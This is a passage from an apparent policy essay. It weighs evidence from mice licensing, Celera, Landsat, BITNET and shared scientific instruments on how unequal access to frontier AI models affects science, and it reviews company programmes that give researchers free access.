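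These figures measure the use of particular mice, and biology as a whole may have gained less. Murray and colleagues note that researchers deterred by the licences worked on other projects in the meantime. If some of them then switched from knock-out mice to DuPont's, the comparison group lost citations and the 30% overstates the effect.

In the second case, Celera, a private company, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the public project continued until 2003, by which time it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft and put the sequences in the public domain. In the meantime, only Celera had the sequences of 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total. Academics could use its data for free in non-commercial research but could not redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to develop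 a product needed a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for the data, although they knew all of it would be free by 2003.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, the average Celera gene had 1.2 papers connecting it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. But the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, so Celera's were probably less promising to begin with. Williams therefore also compared each Celera gene before and after it became public, and compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which of these two groups a gene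 would be in. She concludes that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%.

The third comparison bears on the argument that an access gap is only a delay. Scientists were soon publishing about the two groups of genes at the same rate, but they continued to know less about the genes that became openly available later. The evidence fits a pattern in which an extra year of restriction left knowledge about a gene one year behind, and that lag stayed the same at least until 2009. The difference in knowledge is statistically significant in some years but not others, so this evidence is only suggestive.

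Williams did not assess whether the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company entered the race, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. If competition sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, that benefit could outweigh the harm from restricting 6% of it for two years. The same could be true of AI, because the companies that restrict frontier models also paid to build them.

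Later evidence suggests, by contrast, that gene patents made no important difference, on average, to follow-on work. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so a simple comparison with other genes would be misleading. The paper used two approaches that deal with this problem, and both supported the same conclusion.

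Celera's contract terms held research back, while patents on the same kind of material apparently did not. The most likely explanation is that a patent discloses the sequence, and an academic can often run an experiment without asking the patent's owner, whereas Celera's users had to accept its contract before they saw the data. Frontier models resemble Celera's database in this respect, since nobody can run one without going through its owner.

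### Cheaper satellite images

For most scientists the obstacle to heavy AI use is money. The mouse and gene studies provide little evidence about the effect of price, so satellite images are a better guide. NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and prohibited buyers from sharing. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A study of how three places had changed would need at least six images, so the minimum cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

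*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and compared the well-photographed half with the rest, before and after 1995. By 1985, cloud cover and technical faults had left some parts of the world with far fewer usable satellite images than others. Easier access should matter most where there are plenty of images to buy, so the blocks with fewer images served as a comparison group.

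The number of papers about the well-photographed blocks tripled relative to the other blocks, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. These multiples start from a very low base, because the average block had only 0.15 papers a year. The chance that anyone published about a block in a given year may be a better guide, and it rose by about half. Nagaraj and colleagues checked that a general boom in environmental science could not explain the result, and that it held when they excluded China, where research was expanding quickly.

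As with the mice, many of the extra papers came from newcomers. Universities ranked from 50th to 200th in the world increased their output more than the top 50 did, and scientists outside the rich countries increased theirs most. Authors who had not used Landsat during the commercial period introduced 3,982 new study locations, about twice as many as established users. They often worked close to home. For new locations outside the United States, the average distance between author and study site was 3,196 km, and it would have been 5,799 km if established users had studied the same sites. One example was research on a freshwater snail that spreads a parasitic disease in Sichuan, which Western scientists might well have ignored.

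However, the findings about newcomers' places and topics are descriptive and do not use the comparison between blocks, so some of this variety might have appeared anyway as science grew outside the rich countries. The study also cannot separate the effect of the 43% price cut from that of the permission to share, which came in at the same time and may have mattered more. Landsat images became completely free only in 2008. Downloads then increased substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*, but more downloads do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

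### Joining a computer network

BITNET, a forerunner of the internet, let academics send each other email and data files. The City University of New York and Yale joined first, in May 1981, and by 1990 it had 225 member institutions. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) used the different joining dates to study collaboration among 270 American universities, as recorded in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991.

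Two universities became about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year once both had joined the network. Any given pair rarely collaborated, so this amounts to about seven more collaborating pairs a year for every 10,000. When only one of the two had joined, nothing changed. This makes general improvement at the universities a less likely explanation, because a university that was improving in every way would probably have collaborated more whether or not its partner was on the network. However, universities chose when to join, so this is a weaker natural experiment than the mouse agreements.

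The benefits were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb sorted the universities into three equal groups by their earlier research funding from the US National Science Foundation. Collaboration between the top and middle groups rose by 133%, with the largest increase between neighbours such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University. Only the middle group published more in total after joining. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide the work, with well-funded laboratories running expensive experiments and sending the data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. Universities in the bottom group may have had too little to offer such a partnership, or too little time for research.

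Because the seven journals published a fairly steady number of papers, more space for middle-ranked universities meant less for others. The study therefore cannot show whether BITNET increased research overall. The number of patents is not limited in this way, and *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly through new teams.

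The National Science Foundation built its network, NSFNET, to connect researchers to its supercomputer centres, so the network gave them access to shared equipment as well as email. *Communication costs in science* (2024) reports that average citations per paper rose by more than 10% after an institution connected, largely because of gains at middle- and top-tier institutions. It doesn't separate the effect of supercomputers from that of email. It also found that researchers cited their own discipline more and others less, whereas easier access to mice and satellite images was accompanied by a wider range of topics.

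### More research, or different research

The most dependable finding across these cases is that easier access changed who took part. Newcomers began using the mice and the satellite images, and BITNET brought middle-ranked universities into more of the leading engineering research. The evidence on total output is weaker, although every study except the one on gene patents found gains of some kind. More papers about one mouse or gene may mean fewer about another. A geneticist who avoids a restricted gene can still do useful work on a different one, so science loses only the difference in value between the two projects, which none of these studies measures. The patents and diagnostic tests come closest to showing a gain in useful results, but they too could partly reflect effort shifted from other work.

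The effect on research topics seems to depend on what the new access makes easier. A cheap image of Sichuan lets a researcher answer a local question. A faster connection to other specialists makes it easier to keep up with one's own field, so researchers may look outside it less. A frontier model could broaden or narrow the range of topics. A parasitologist might use one to write image-analysis software she could never afford to commission, while hundreds of mathematicians might use theirs on the same list of famous problems.

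### How far the findings carry over to AI

Frontier models differ from the earlier tools in several ways that affect how much scientists lose without them.

| Tool | What a scientist without access could do | Main barrier | What the owner or operator gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont's mice | Engineer a new mouse, which took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents | Licence terms | Licence revenue and a share of sales from resulting products |
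| Celera's genes | Wait up to two years for the public sequence | Contract terms and fees | Data sales, licences and its own products |
| Landsat images, 1985–1995 | Very little at first, as other satellites offered few alternatives | Price and a ban on sharing | Image sales |
| BITNET | Telephone, fax, post or travel | The university had not joined | Easier communication among members |
| Frontier models | Use an older, cheaper or open-weight model | Price, usage caps, permission, or no sale at all | Sales, publicity and the discoveries themselves |

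Researchers gain less from official access to a tool when they already have a workable version of it. The mouse study includes a small test of this. Before the agreements, Cre-lox mice were hard to get, while the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds and supplies research mice, already distributed Oncomice in defiance of DuPont. Opening access increased citations in basic research journals by 120% for Cre-lox mice but had no significant effect on them for Oncomice. The difference is in the expected direction, but its exact size is uncertain because only 28 of the mice were Cre-lox.

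Most scientists now have a workable version of AI, so a 20% or 30% loss of research would be a considerable overestimate for routine work such as correcting English. The earlier studies are a better guide to tasks that a weaker model cannot do at all. The system built on Kimi K3 failed on every problem in First Proof's October round, so a mathematician who can use only that model may be in much the same position as a biologist who needed a Cre-lox mouse in 1995.

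The evidence is also stronger on permission than on price, because only one of the four main cases, Landsat, involved a large price change that economists could study, and that change came with looser rules. At the rates Denain estimates, the price of a fixed AI capability falls by 43%, a cut as large as Landsat's, every three or four months. Scientists get these cuts without any change in policy if they can make do with an older model, but not if they need the strongest one.

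The terms of access matter even when the price is low. Celera let academics use its data for free for non-commercial work, yet research on its genes still suffered. A scientist deciding whether to spend three years on a gene would have had reason to worry about what she could do with the results. Free access to an AI model could have a similar weakness if the owner can withdraw it during a project, or if the scientist's university will not approve the terms.

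The benefits of access also took time to grow. The effect of opening access to the mice roughly doubled between the early and later years, and collaboration on BITNET rose most two and three years after both universities had joined. Researchers needed time to hear about the tool, win grants and train students. A frontier model is often out of date within months, but skills in using one model mostly carry over to the next, so scientists can still build up experience, though only if their access continues. A study that followed them for only a few months after they received a subscription would probably miss much of the benefit.

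Widening access to the earlier tools also cost little. Once DuPont and the National Institutes of Health had agreed, the Jackson Laboratory could breed as many mice as researchers ordered, for a small fee. A gene sequence or a satellite image costs almost nothing to copy, but each additional user of a frontier model takes up computing time. Someone would have to pay for that time even if the legal barriers were removed, so the natural experiments show the benefits of wider access but are little help in judging whether those benefits would justify the cost of providing it for AI.

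The largest difference is that the owners of the earlier tools competed with their users for discoveries on a much smaller scale, if at all. Celera came closest, as it did its own research and applied for patents on genes. But it could not investigate 1,682 genes by itself, and when outsiders stayed away, much of the work did not get done. DuPont wanted a share of the revenue from other people's products, and Landsat's private operator wanted to sell satellite images.

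An AI company can put thousands of agents to work on the problems that outsiders would have chosen, and it may solve them sooner. Outsiders with the same model would have solved some of the problems in OpenAI's October release. The earlier studies are therefore a poor guide to lost output in fields where companies are active. Competition from the company also leaves excluded researchers worse off than in the earlier cases. A biologist without a Cre-lox mouse could turn to another project and expect the original question to still be open when the terms changed, but a mathematician waiting for a model to go on sale may find that the company has already solved the problem.

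The Landsat results suggest that newcomers study places and subjects that established users have overlooked. There is little reason to expect a company in California to study snails in Sichuan, for example, because such questions bring little publicity and noticing them often takes local knowledge. If the same pattern holds for AI, science would still lose from unequal access, and the discoveries most at risk are those that neither the companies nor their best-connected partners would think to look for.

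## How frontier AI compares with accelerators, telescopes and supercomputers

Mice, gene sequences and satellite images are cheap to reproduce, so their owners could have shared them widely at any time. Large instruments stay scarce even when their owners are willing to share them. Few physicists will ever work at a large particle accelerator, and most astronomers who ask for time on the James Webb Space Telescope do not get it. Yet hardly anyone concludes that these instruments hold science back. By analogy, science could do well even if few people can use frontier models, as long as those few choose good problems and everyone else can read the results.

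Whether the analogy holds depends on the older instruments' rules about who can use them, what users owe in return and what the owner may do.

### CERN and the Webb telescope

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at almost the speed of light. Its 25 member states are contributing 1,232 million Swiss francs in 2026, according to CERN. Each state's share depends mainly on its national income. Germany pays 252 million francs and Estonia about 2 million. CERN's total revenue in 2025, including income from other sources, was 1,438 million francs, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

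Physicists get access to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) through their universities rather than by buying time on it. A university joins one of the collaborations that build and run the detectors, and its staff and students then work on data that all the members share. CERN (2023) counted about 12,200 people in such collaborations at the end of 2022. Italy had 1,527 users and Germany 1,225, although Italy contributes less than half as much money. At the end of 2025, nearly 3,300 doctoral students were working on LHC experiments, and the four largest collaborations had submitted 253 papers that year. They also release data to the public, usually starting about five years after collecting them. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia and Belarus in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, and most physicists at Russian and Belarusian institutes lost their access.

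Astronomers compete for time on the James Webb Space Telescope. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which operates it, runs one main round of proposals a year. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports that 254 of the 2,855 valid proposals reviewed in the round that ended in March 2026 succeeded. Applicants had asked for 99,782 hours of observing and received 8,009, or about one hour in twelve. In the next round, demand rose to 3,639 proposals requesting 18 times the 7,700 hours on offer.

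About 550 astronomers took part in the March review. Outside reviewers graded the smallest requests separately, and their scores decided the ranking. Panels scored every larger proposal, then met to discuss the top third. According to STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, anyone may apply, whatever their nationality or employer, and without their university's endorsement. STScI funds only researchers in the United States, so winning telescope time does not always bring the money to use it.

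Astronomers who win time on the James Webb Space Telescope have their data to themselves for 12 months by default, after which anyone can download them. The largest programmes get no exclusive period, and 28% of the hours awarded in March will produce data that go public immediately. In 2023 NASA wanted to abolish the exclusive period to comply with a White House policy on open data (Horizons, *No more data protection for the James Webb Space Telescope?*, 2023), but the 12-month default remains. Astronomers with heavy teaching loads or small teams had reason to worry about the proposal, because a larger group could have analysed their observations first.

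The archive partly makes up for the scarcity of telescope time. An astronomer whose proposal fails can study other people's observations a year later, and archived data has for years been the basis for a large share of the papers from Webb's predecessor, the Hubble Space Telescope. But Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz acknowledge that there was no time for many excellent proposals that reviewers liked.

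### Anonymous review

Hubble also provides evidence on how much admission rules matter when supply is fixed. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, examined 15,545 applications over 16 rounds and found that 23% of proposals led by men succeeded, compared with 19% of those led by women. STScI hid applicants' identities in stages, first taking the lead scientist's name off the front page and finally, in 2018, removing all information about the team. The gap in success rates was about five percentage points before these changes and a little over two afterwards. Male reviewers rated women's proposals worse than men's before the changes, but not after.

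Anonymous review had a larger effect on newcomers. Berkowitz (2021) reports in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* that 30% of the winning proposals in the first three fully anonymous rounds came from people who had never led a successful one, compared with around 5% in the decade before. Webb has used anonymous review from the start, and 46% of the lead scientists in its latest round were new to the role, although a young telescope will have more newcomers anyway.

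These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in astronomy may explain part of the difference. They also do not show that the newcomers' science was better. But STScI changed who used Hubble without adding observing time.

Hubble's reviewers read about a team's expertise only after they have ranked its proposal. An AI company could similarly let reviewers judge the science before anyone checks the applicant. It could not keep applicants anonymous throughout, because it has to know who is asking for help with a virus.

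### Synchrotrons and supercomputers

A synchrotron is a ring in which fast electrons give off intense X-rays, which scientists use to study proteins, batteries and other materials. Researchers who publish their results usually pay nothing. At the ESRF, the European synchrotron in Grenoble, access through peer review is free but slower than paid access, according to ESRF's *Our services*. ESRF puts the delay at six to nine months. Paying customers get a rapid, confidential service, which more than 300 clients in 35 countries have used.

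The US Department of Energy (DOE) opens laboratories called user facilities to outside researchers, whom it selects on the merit of their proposals, according to DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Users who intend to publish pay no fees, while those who want to keep their results private pay the full cost. Paying users also keep the rights to new inventions, with limited exceptions, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*. Paying can get users faster access, but scientists without money can still use the same equipment if they intend to publish. The department has 27 such facilities, which serve nearly 39,000 users a year, according to DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*.

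The INCITE programme allocates up to 60% of the time on two of the fastest supercomputers, Aurora in Illinois and Frontier in Tennessee, according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). It is open to academics, government scientists and companies. During a four-month review, experts judge the science and the computing centres check that the software is ready to run (INCITE, 2026). In the latest completed round, 143 teams asked for more than 141 million node-hours, a node being one of the thousands of computers that make up the machine. The average request would occupy 1,000 nodes for about six weeks. INCITE reserves 10% of its available time for scientists within ten years of their doctorate, and 14 of them won projects.

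### Frontier AI beside the public instruments

Frontier AI is not unusually expensive to build compared with other major scientific instruments. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, estimates the lifetime costs of the James Webb Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider at about $10 billion each. The latest upgrade of the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago, cost $815 million, according to Photonics Online (2026). A leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, not counting the data centres that a company builds to serve its customers.

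| | LHC | Webb telescope | Advanced Photon Source | Aurora supercomputer | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | About $10 billion | About $10 billion | $815 million for the latest upgrade | About $500 million | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Cost of one more user | Small for shared data, large for a new experiment | Hours that another team loses | Beam time that another team loses | Node-hours that another team loses | Computing time, which the company can add |
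| Owner | 25 member states, through CERN | NASA, with European and Canadian partners | US government | US government | A company |
| Who gets in | Members of collaborating institutes | Winners of anonymous review | Winners of peer review, or users who pay full cost | Mostly winners of peer review | Staff, chosen partners and customers |
| Release of results | Papers, then public data after some years | Public data within a year by default | Publication, unless the user pays | Publication, unless the user pays | At the discretion of the owner or customer |
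| Working life | Decades | Probably 20 years or more | Decades, with upgrades | Five to seven years | Months at the frontier |
| Range of uses | Particle and nuclear physics | Astronomy | Materials, chemistry, biology and more | Simulation and data analysis in many fields | Nearly every field |

Of the three, the supercomputer is most like frontier AI. It serves many disciplines and goes out of date fairly quickly, and a government that wants more capacity can buy another.

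### Capacity that money can expand

The Webb telescope's programme already fills about 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Meeting requests for 138,460 hours would require launching more telescopes, so every hour that one team wins is lost to the others. Thousands of people can use the same AI model at once, and an AI company can add processors to serve more. Adding them takes time, but after that the number of scientists who can use a public model depends mainly on who pays.

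Each use of a frontier model costs money, which weakens the usual case for public ownership. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* explains that governments and philanthropists have traditionally funded big instruments because they cost a lot to build and relatively little to run, and no single university or company would use one enough to justify buying it. Frontier models also cost a lot to build, but they are expensive to run as well, and they have so many paying customers that companies build them without public money. A scientist who cannot afford tokens may therefore need a grant more than a new public machine.

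Public funders already give individual teams instrument time worth millions of dollars, on the scale of the largest AI runs. If the Webb telescope observes for 8,000 hours a year over 20 years, its $10 billion cost averages $62,500 an hour. The average successful observing proposal in the latest round won 35 hours, worth about $2.2 million. The ten largest averaged 143 hours, or almost $9 million each, which is more than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have cost at list price. These are average costs, and cancelling one observing programme would save very little, whereas a company that runs fewer agents can use the processors for something else.

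Ordinary use is far cheaper. The five-person laboratory's daily work with GPT-6.2 Astra agents costs $7,800 per person a year. At that rate, everyone who uses the Department of Energy's facilities in a year could work with the agents daily for about $300 million a year, well under half the one-time cost of the Advanced Photon Source upgrade.

The comparison with shared scientific facilities is weakest for unreleased models. The Space Telescope Science Institute turns astronomers away because there isn't enough telescope time, while AI companies keep their strongest models from outsiders for commercial or safety reasons. Giving a few dozen academics access would take some capacity from other work, but no physical limit prevents it.

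### Owners who compete with their users

Under the Department of Energy's definition, a user facility must not compete with a capability that private firms already offer. This rule protects companies from subsidised rivals, and a public AI service that only duplicated what OpenAI and Anthropic sell could break it. Scientists have no equivalent protection from the owner of a private model.

Public facilities also employ scientists who want to make discoveries. Webb's partners, for example, reserved observing time for the teams that built its instruments. But rules limit direct races between insiders and outsiders. Applicants normally need a scientific reason to repeat an approved observation of the same target with the same instrument settings and a similar exposure time. Another team may still pursue the same question in a different way, though reviewers may reject one of two overlapping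 proposals. Julia Stadlmann had no such protection in the race over prime gaps.

Merit review also exposes unpublished ideas to the applicant's rivals, who are often the people best able to judge a proposal. STScI keeps the scientific case confidential, even for successful proposals, and publishes only the abstract and details of the observations. It forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools and warns applicants that any text they enter into one becomes public domain, though this is overstated for services that promise confidentiality by contract.

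A reviewer who stole an idea from a Webb telescope proposal would have to win observing time in a later round to use it, whereas an AI company that misused a customer's draft could start a computing run the same day. Working with a model every day also exposes far more of a scientist's work than a proposal does, because it includes failed attempts and half-formed guesses.

### Yearly rounds and short-lived models

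Applications for the next round of observing time on the Webb telescope closed on 1 October 2026. Applicants will hear in March 2027, and observing will begin in July (STScI, 2026). Nine months is a reasonable wait for a telescope that should last for decades. If a mathematician had applied in September for time on GPT-6 Astra on the same schedule, OpenAI would have replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, four months before the mathematician learned the outcome. Winners of INCITE's current round also had to apply well ahead, in June 2026 for computing time in 2027, but a supercomputer changes little in that time.

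An allocation could avoid this by giving the scientist a computing budget to spend on whichever model is best at the time. Decisions could also be faster. Astronomers can get advance approval to interrupt Webb's schedule for events such as a nearby star exploding, and the institute's director can award time outside the yearly round. A similar reserve would help a researcher whose problem has suddenly become solvable, though it would help less if a competing company could do the work in a few days.

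The number of potential users is a harder problem. The Space Telescope Science Institute needed about one reviewer for every five proposals to use the Webb telescope, all in astronomy. If 1% of the 1.3 million people who use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week applied for computing time, the same ratio would require about 2,500 experts from nearly every discipline. They would spend much of their effort on requests that cost less than an hour of a referee's time. Peer review makes sense for requests of perhaps tens of thousands of dollars or more, and simpler rules would be enough for the rest.

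The rising number of proposals is already straining review committees, so people who applied to use Webb this year may have to review the next batch or nominate a colleague to do so, according to STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates*. Nobody has established how much of the increase comes from AI, but Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz remind applicants that selection "is not a lottery" and tell them to be thoughtful about using AI. They say the people who submitted the most proposals in the last round had none accepted, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

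Republic of Science predicts that such pressure will spread. If language models make hypotheses almost effortless to produce, progress will depend more on the capacity to test them, and telescopes, synchrotrons and automated laboratories will become more valuable. This is already plausible in astronomy, where researchers had more ideas than observing time long before chatbots. On this view, a biologist may be held back more by a shortage of beam time than by using last year's model. The only equivalent bottleneck in mathematics is the time it takes to read and check proofs.

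### Baldi's "AI telescope"

Some researchers draw the opposite lesson, that governments should build a similarly large instrument for AI. Baldi, in *The Need for New “AI Telescopes”*, calls for the largest data and computing centre on Earth, where academics could train the most powerful models and study them. He considers intelligence a subject for natural science, as the sky is for astronomers, and thinks it dangerous if only companies can examine its most advanced forms. Like Koukoulopoulos, he takes CERN as a model. Hundreds of permanent staff would work with thousands of academic laboratories, ideally from several countries.

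Baldi rejects the cheaper alternative, in which groups of universities share clusters costing between $10 million and $100 million. In a longer version of the proposal, he judges that these would be too small by a factor of at least 100. He expects his own centre to cost more than $100 billion over time, and perhaps $1 trillion if it runs for one or two decades. Even the lower figure, spread over ten years, would pay for a new Webb telescope every year. Baldi does not break the estimate down, and his example of an advanced model was still GPT-4, so the estimate is best taken as a rough guide to scale.

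Webb and the LHC show that governments will spend $10 billion on an instrument with no commercial use. They are weaker evidence that governments would spend ten times as much on one whose hardware needs replacing every few years. Baldi acknowledges that AI progresses so fast that the centre would have to make decisions quickly throughout its life, and that, unlike a telescope, it would put academics in direct competition with industry. He suggests involving companies from the start, by sharing costs, data and hardware. That might win their support, but it could also leave the centre dependent on the firms it was meant to balance.

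Timing may be the greatest weakness of a public AI model. The Advanced Photon Source upgrade took more than a decade to plan and complete, and a telescope that opens late is almost as useful to astronomers as one that opens on time. But a public AI model released two years late would be well behind the commercial models available by then.

The proposal makes most sense for people who study AI. To help the many scientists who only want to use a good model, the centre would have to run a service for millions of users. Baldi raises this problem but does not resolve it. A much smaller public centre could still be useful. Republic of Science cites a finding by Boudou and McKeon that extra public computing capacity lets researchers study newer and less popular topics, including some they had not worked on before. This fits what happened when satellite images became cheaper.

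### Private telescopes and gene sequencers

Science has relied on privately owned instruments before. Rich donors paid for most of the great American telescopes of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The Carnegie Institution's telescope at Mount Wilson, California, had a 100-inch mirror, the largest in the world from 1917 until the late 1940s. Edwin Hubble, a Carnegie staff member, used it to show that other galaxies lie far beyond our own and that more distant ones recede faster. Astronomers everywhere could build on these results without visiting the observatory.

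But for decades the telescope was mainly for the institution's own astronomers and their guests, and women could not officially observe there until the 1960s. In 1955 Margaret Burbidge observed at Mount Wilson by posing as the assistant of her husband, Geoffrey, a theorist. American astronomers at universities without a large telescope pressed for a public one, and in 1958 the National Science Foundation chose Kitt Peak in Arizona as the site of a national observatory open to all on merit. The university consortium formed to run it now also runs STScI.

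The Carnegie Institution was a charity that wanted discoveries for their own sake, so the commercial history of gene sequencing is a closer precedent for frontier AI. In 1998, the company that made the leading sequencing machines set up Celera but kept selling the same machines to Celera's rival, the public Human Genome Project, and so profited from both sides. Celera could restrict access to its data, but it could not stop the public project from buying those machines and using them to help finish the sequence.

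DNA sequencing has become a routine purchase. Sequencing a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and now costs well under $1,000. A few companies still make most of the machines, but a small laboratory can send samples to a university centre and pay per sample. The manufacturer generally does not decide which genes scientists may study and has no claim on what they find. Public AI models could follow the same path, and falling token prices suggest that this is already happening for any given level of capability. An unreleased model would be like a sequencer that the manufacturer refuses to sell and uses to pursue its customers' questions before they can.

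### Which version of the analogy survives

In one respect, scientists can get access to AI models more easily than to accelerators, telescopes or supercomputers. Anyone in a supported country with $20 and a bank card can start using a strong model the same day, without submitting a proposal and waiting for a committee that will probably reject it. If anything, the comparison with these facilities understates how open access to the public models is, except for people who need a large budget or work in a restricted field.

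The comparison with scientific instruments does not justify companies keeping models to themselves. Having only one Webb telescope does little harm to science because outsiders can compete for time on the quality of their ideas, the operator does not compete with them for discoveries, and the data become public within about a year. Some good projects still get no time. Telescope time at Mount Wilson was also scarce, but there was no open competition for it. The observatory produced great discoveries but excluded able people for reasons unrelated to their science.

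A company could adopt most of these rules without releasing a model. It could reserve a share of computing time on its strongest system for outside proposals and have independent experts choose among them. Its own teams could agree not to work on the chosen problems for a fixed period. The company would then publish the full record, including failed attempts, just as telescope data become public after an astronomer's year of exclusive use.

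## Schemes that give researchers access, and whom they reach

Companies mostly give researchers free or discounted use of models already on sale, while governments mostly offer computers and leave scientists to find a model to run on them. None of the main schemes, as announced, includes the unreleased models that produced results such as the Navier–Stokes proof.

### OpenAI's free subscriptions

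On 29 July 2026, OpenAI promised 100,000 academics free access to its frontier models through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Each would get a year of use roughly equivalent to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). OpenAI limited the programme to degree-granting universities and colleges with high research activity. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris were among the first participants.

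Within two weeks OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, and decided to fill the first 10,000 by lottery. In November it changed the terms for new recipients, as it explained in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*.

| | Pilot, from July | Next round, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Overall target | 100,000 researchers | 200,000 researchers |
| Plan, with its list price for a year | Roughly ChatGPT Pro, $2,400 | ChatGPT Plus, $240 |
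| Colleagues each recipient can invite | Four | Two |
| Selection | Lottery among eligible applicants | First come, first served |
| Size of the round | 10,000 seats at first | 50,000 grants, or up to 150,000 seats |

By mid-November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). OpenAI said that most of them would have stayed within the limits of Plus, and that the cheaper plan would let it help more research teams. Plus is a sensible choice for a biologist who asks a few questions a day, but it does little for researchers such as Gusev and Bernal Neira, who kept reaching the usage caps on four subscriptions.

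The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research, which also covers NextGenAI, a $50 million initiative for research institutions, and OpenAI's work with the Department of Energy. Divided among the original 100,000 researchers, $250 million would be $2,500 each, slightly more than the list price of a year of Pro. Subtracting NextGenAI's share leaves at most $2,000 each, which is less than that price.

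The November terms make the programme much cheaper. A year of Pro for 100,000 people would cost $240 million at list price. If the first 20,000 all have a year of Pro and another 180,000 get a year of Plus, the total is about $91 million. OpenAI would then reach twice as many people for about 60% less at list price. Its actual spending could be much lower still, because a subscriber who rarely uses the model costs the company very little.

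UNESCO's 2021 science report counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018. The original target would reach 1.1% of them and the new one 2.2%. Many of the rest work for companies that can buy their own subscriptions, so each target would reach a larger share of academics. But the July rules favoured research-intensive universities, whose staff are also the most likely to have a grant that could pay for a subscription. A lecturer at a teaching college, who probably has no such grant, could not apply.

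Replacing the lottery also makes it harder to measure how access affects research. OpenAI's economists studied more than 1,800 researchers in the pilot, who estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. People are poor judges of how long something they didn't do would have taken, and the estimate had no comparison group, although the lottery had created one by turning away thousands of eligible people at random. Offering access first come, first served creates no such group, and it favours people who hear about the offer early.

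### Anthropic and Google

In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 seats for one year and said it intended to go well beyond that number, according to *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. The offer is open to scientists at academic and nonprofit research institutions around the world, and a group can be one person, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*. An ecologist at an independent field station that grants no degrees could therefore qualify for Anthropic's programme but not for OpenAI's original one. Anthropic at first restricted biologists and chemists to its Opus models, so they got less from the offer.

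Anthropic also gives free credits to particular projects. It had mainly supported biology, but in August it invited applications from other fields, including for projects that need a lot of computing, as its own result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did. Of all the company programmes, this is the most similar to an observatory's large proposals. A mathematician could ask for enough tokens to run a long search, which no subscription would cover, but Anthropic decides which projects are important enough. In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) reported that the company had supported hundreds of projects since May 2025 and named 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners. If the foundations choose which scientists get the credits, the programme will depend less on Anthropic's own priorities.

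Google is making a much smaller offer, giving 200 European scientists access to its frontier models and specialised tools such as AlphaFold 3, according to Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026). The European Union has about 2 million researchers, so this reaches roughly one in 10,000.

### From an award to a working account

Companies count the seats they award, but a scientist who receives one may not be able to use it. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined the public terms of ten access programmes in September 2026, six of them run by AI companies. Nine stated who could apply, and five admitted only certain types of institution. But six of the ten did not specify how long access would last, and seven gave no measure of whether recipients used it or achieved anything with it.

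Lavinda also followed her own award at an unnamed American university, a workspace for 25 people. She wanted to use it with supervised students, on public or unrestricted data only. The university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She did so and got an automated ticket. Eighteen days later nobody had given her a decision, asked for documents or told her who was responsible, and she had still heard nothing when she published the paper.

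This case shows how the same award can be more useful at a well-organised university, though one account from the person who made the request doesn't establish how common such delays are. If an institution already has a contract with an AI company and staff who review new tools, a scientist may be able to start within days. Elsewhere the first applicant has to find out who can approve the tool, possibly while a one-year award is running out. Lavinda suggests that programmes report how many awards lead to real use and how long that takes. A company could easily collect both figures, since it can see when an account becomes active.

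### What donors control

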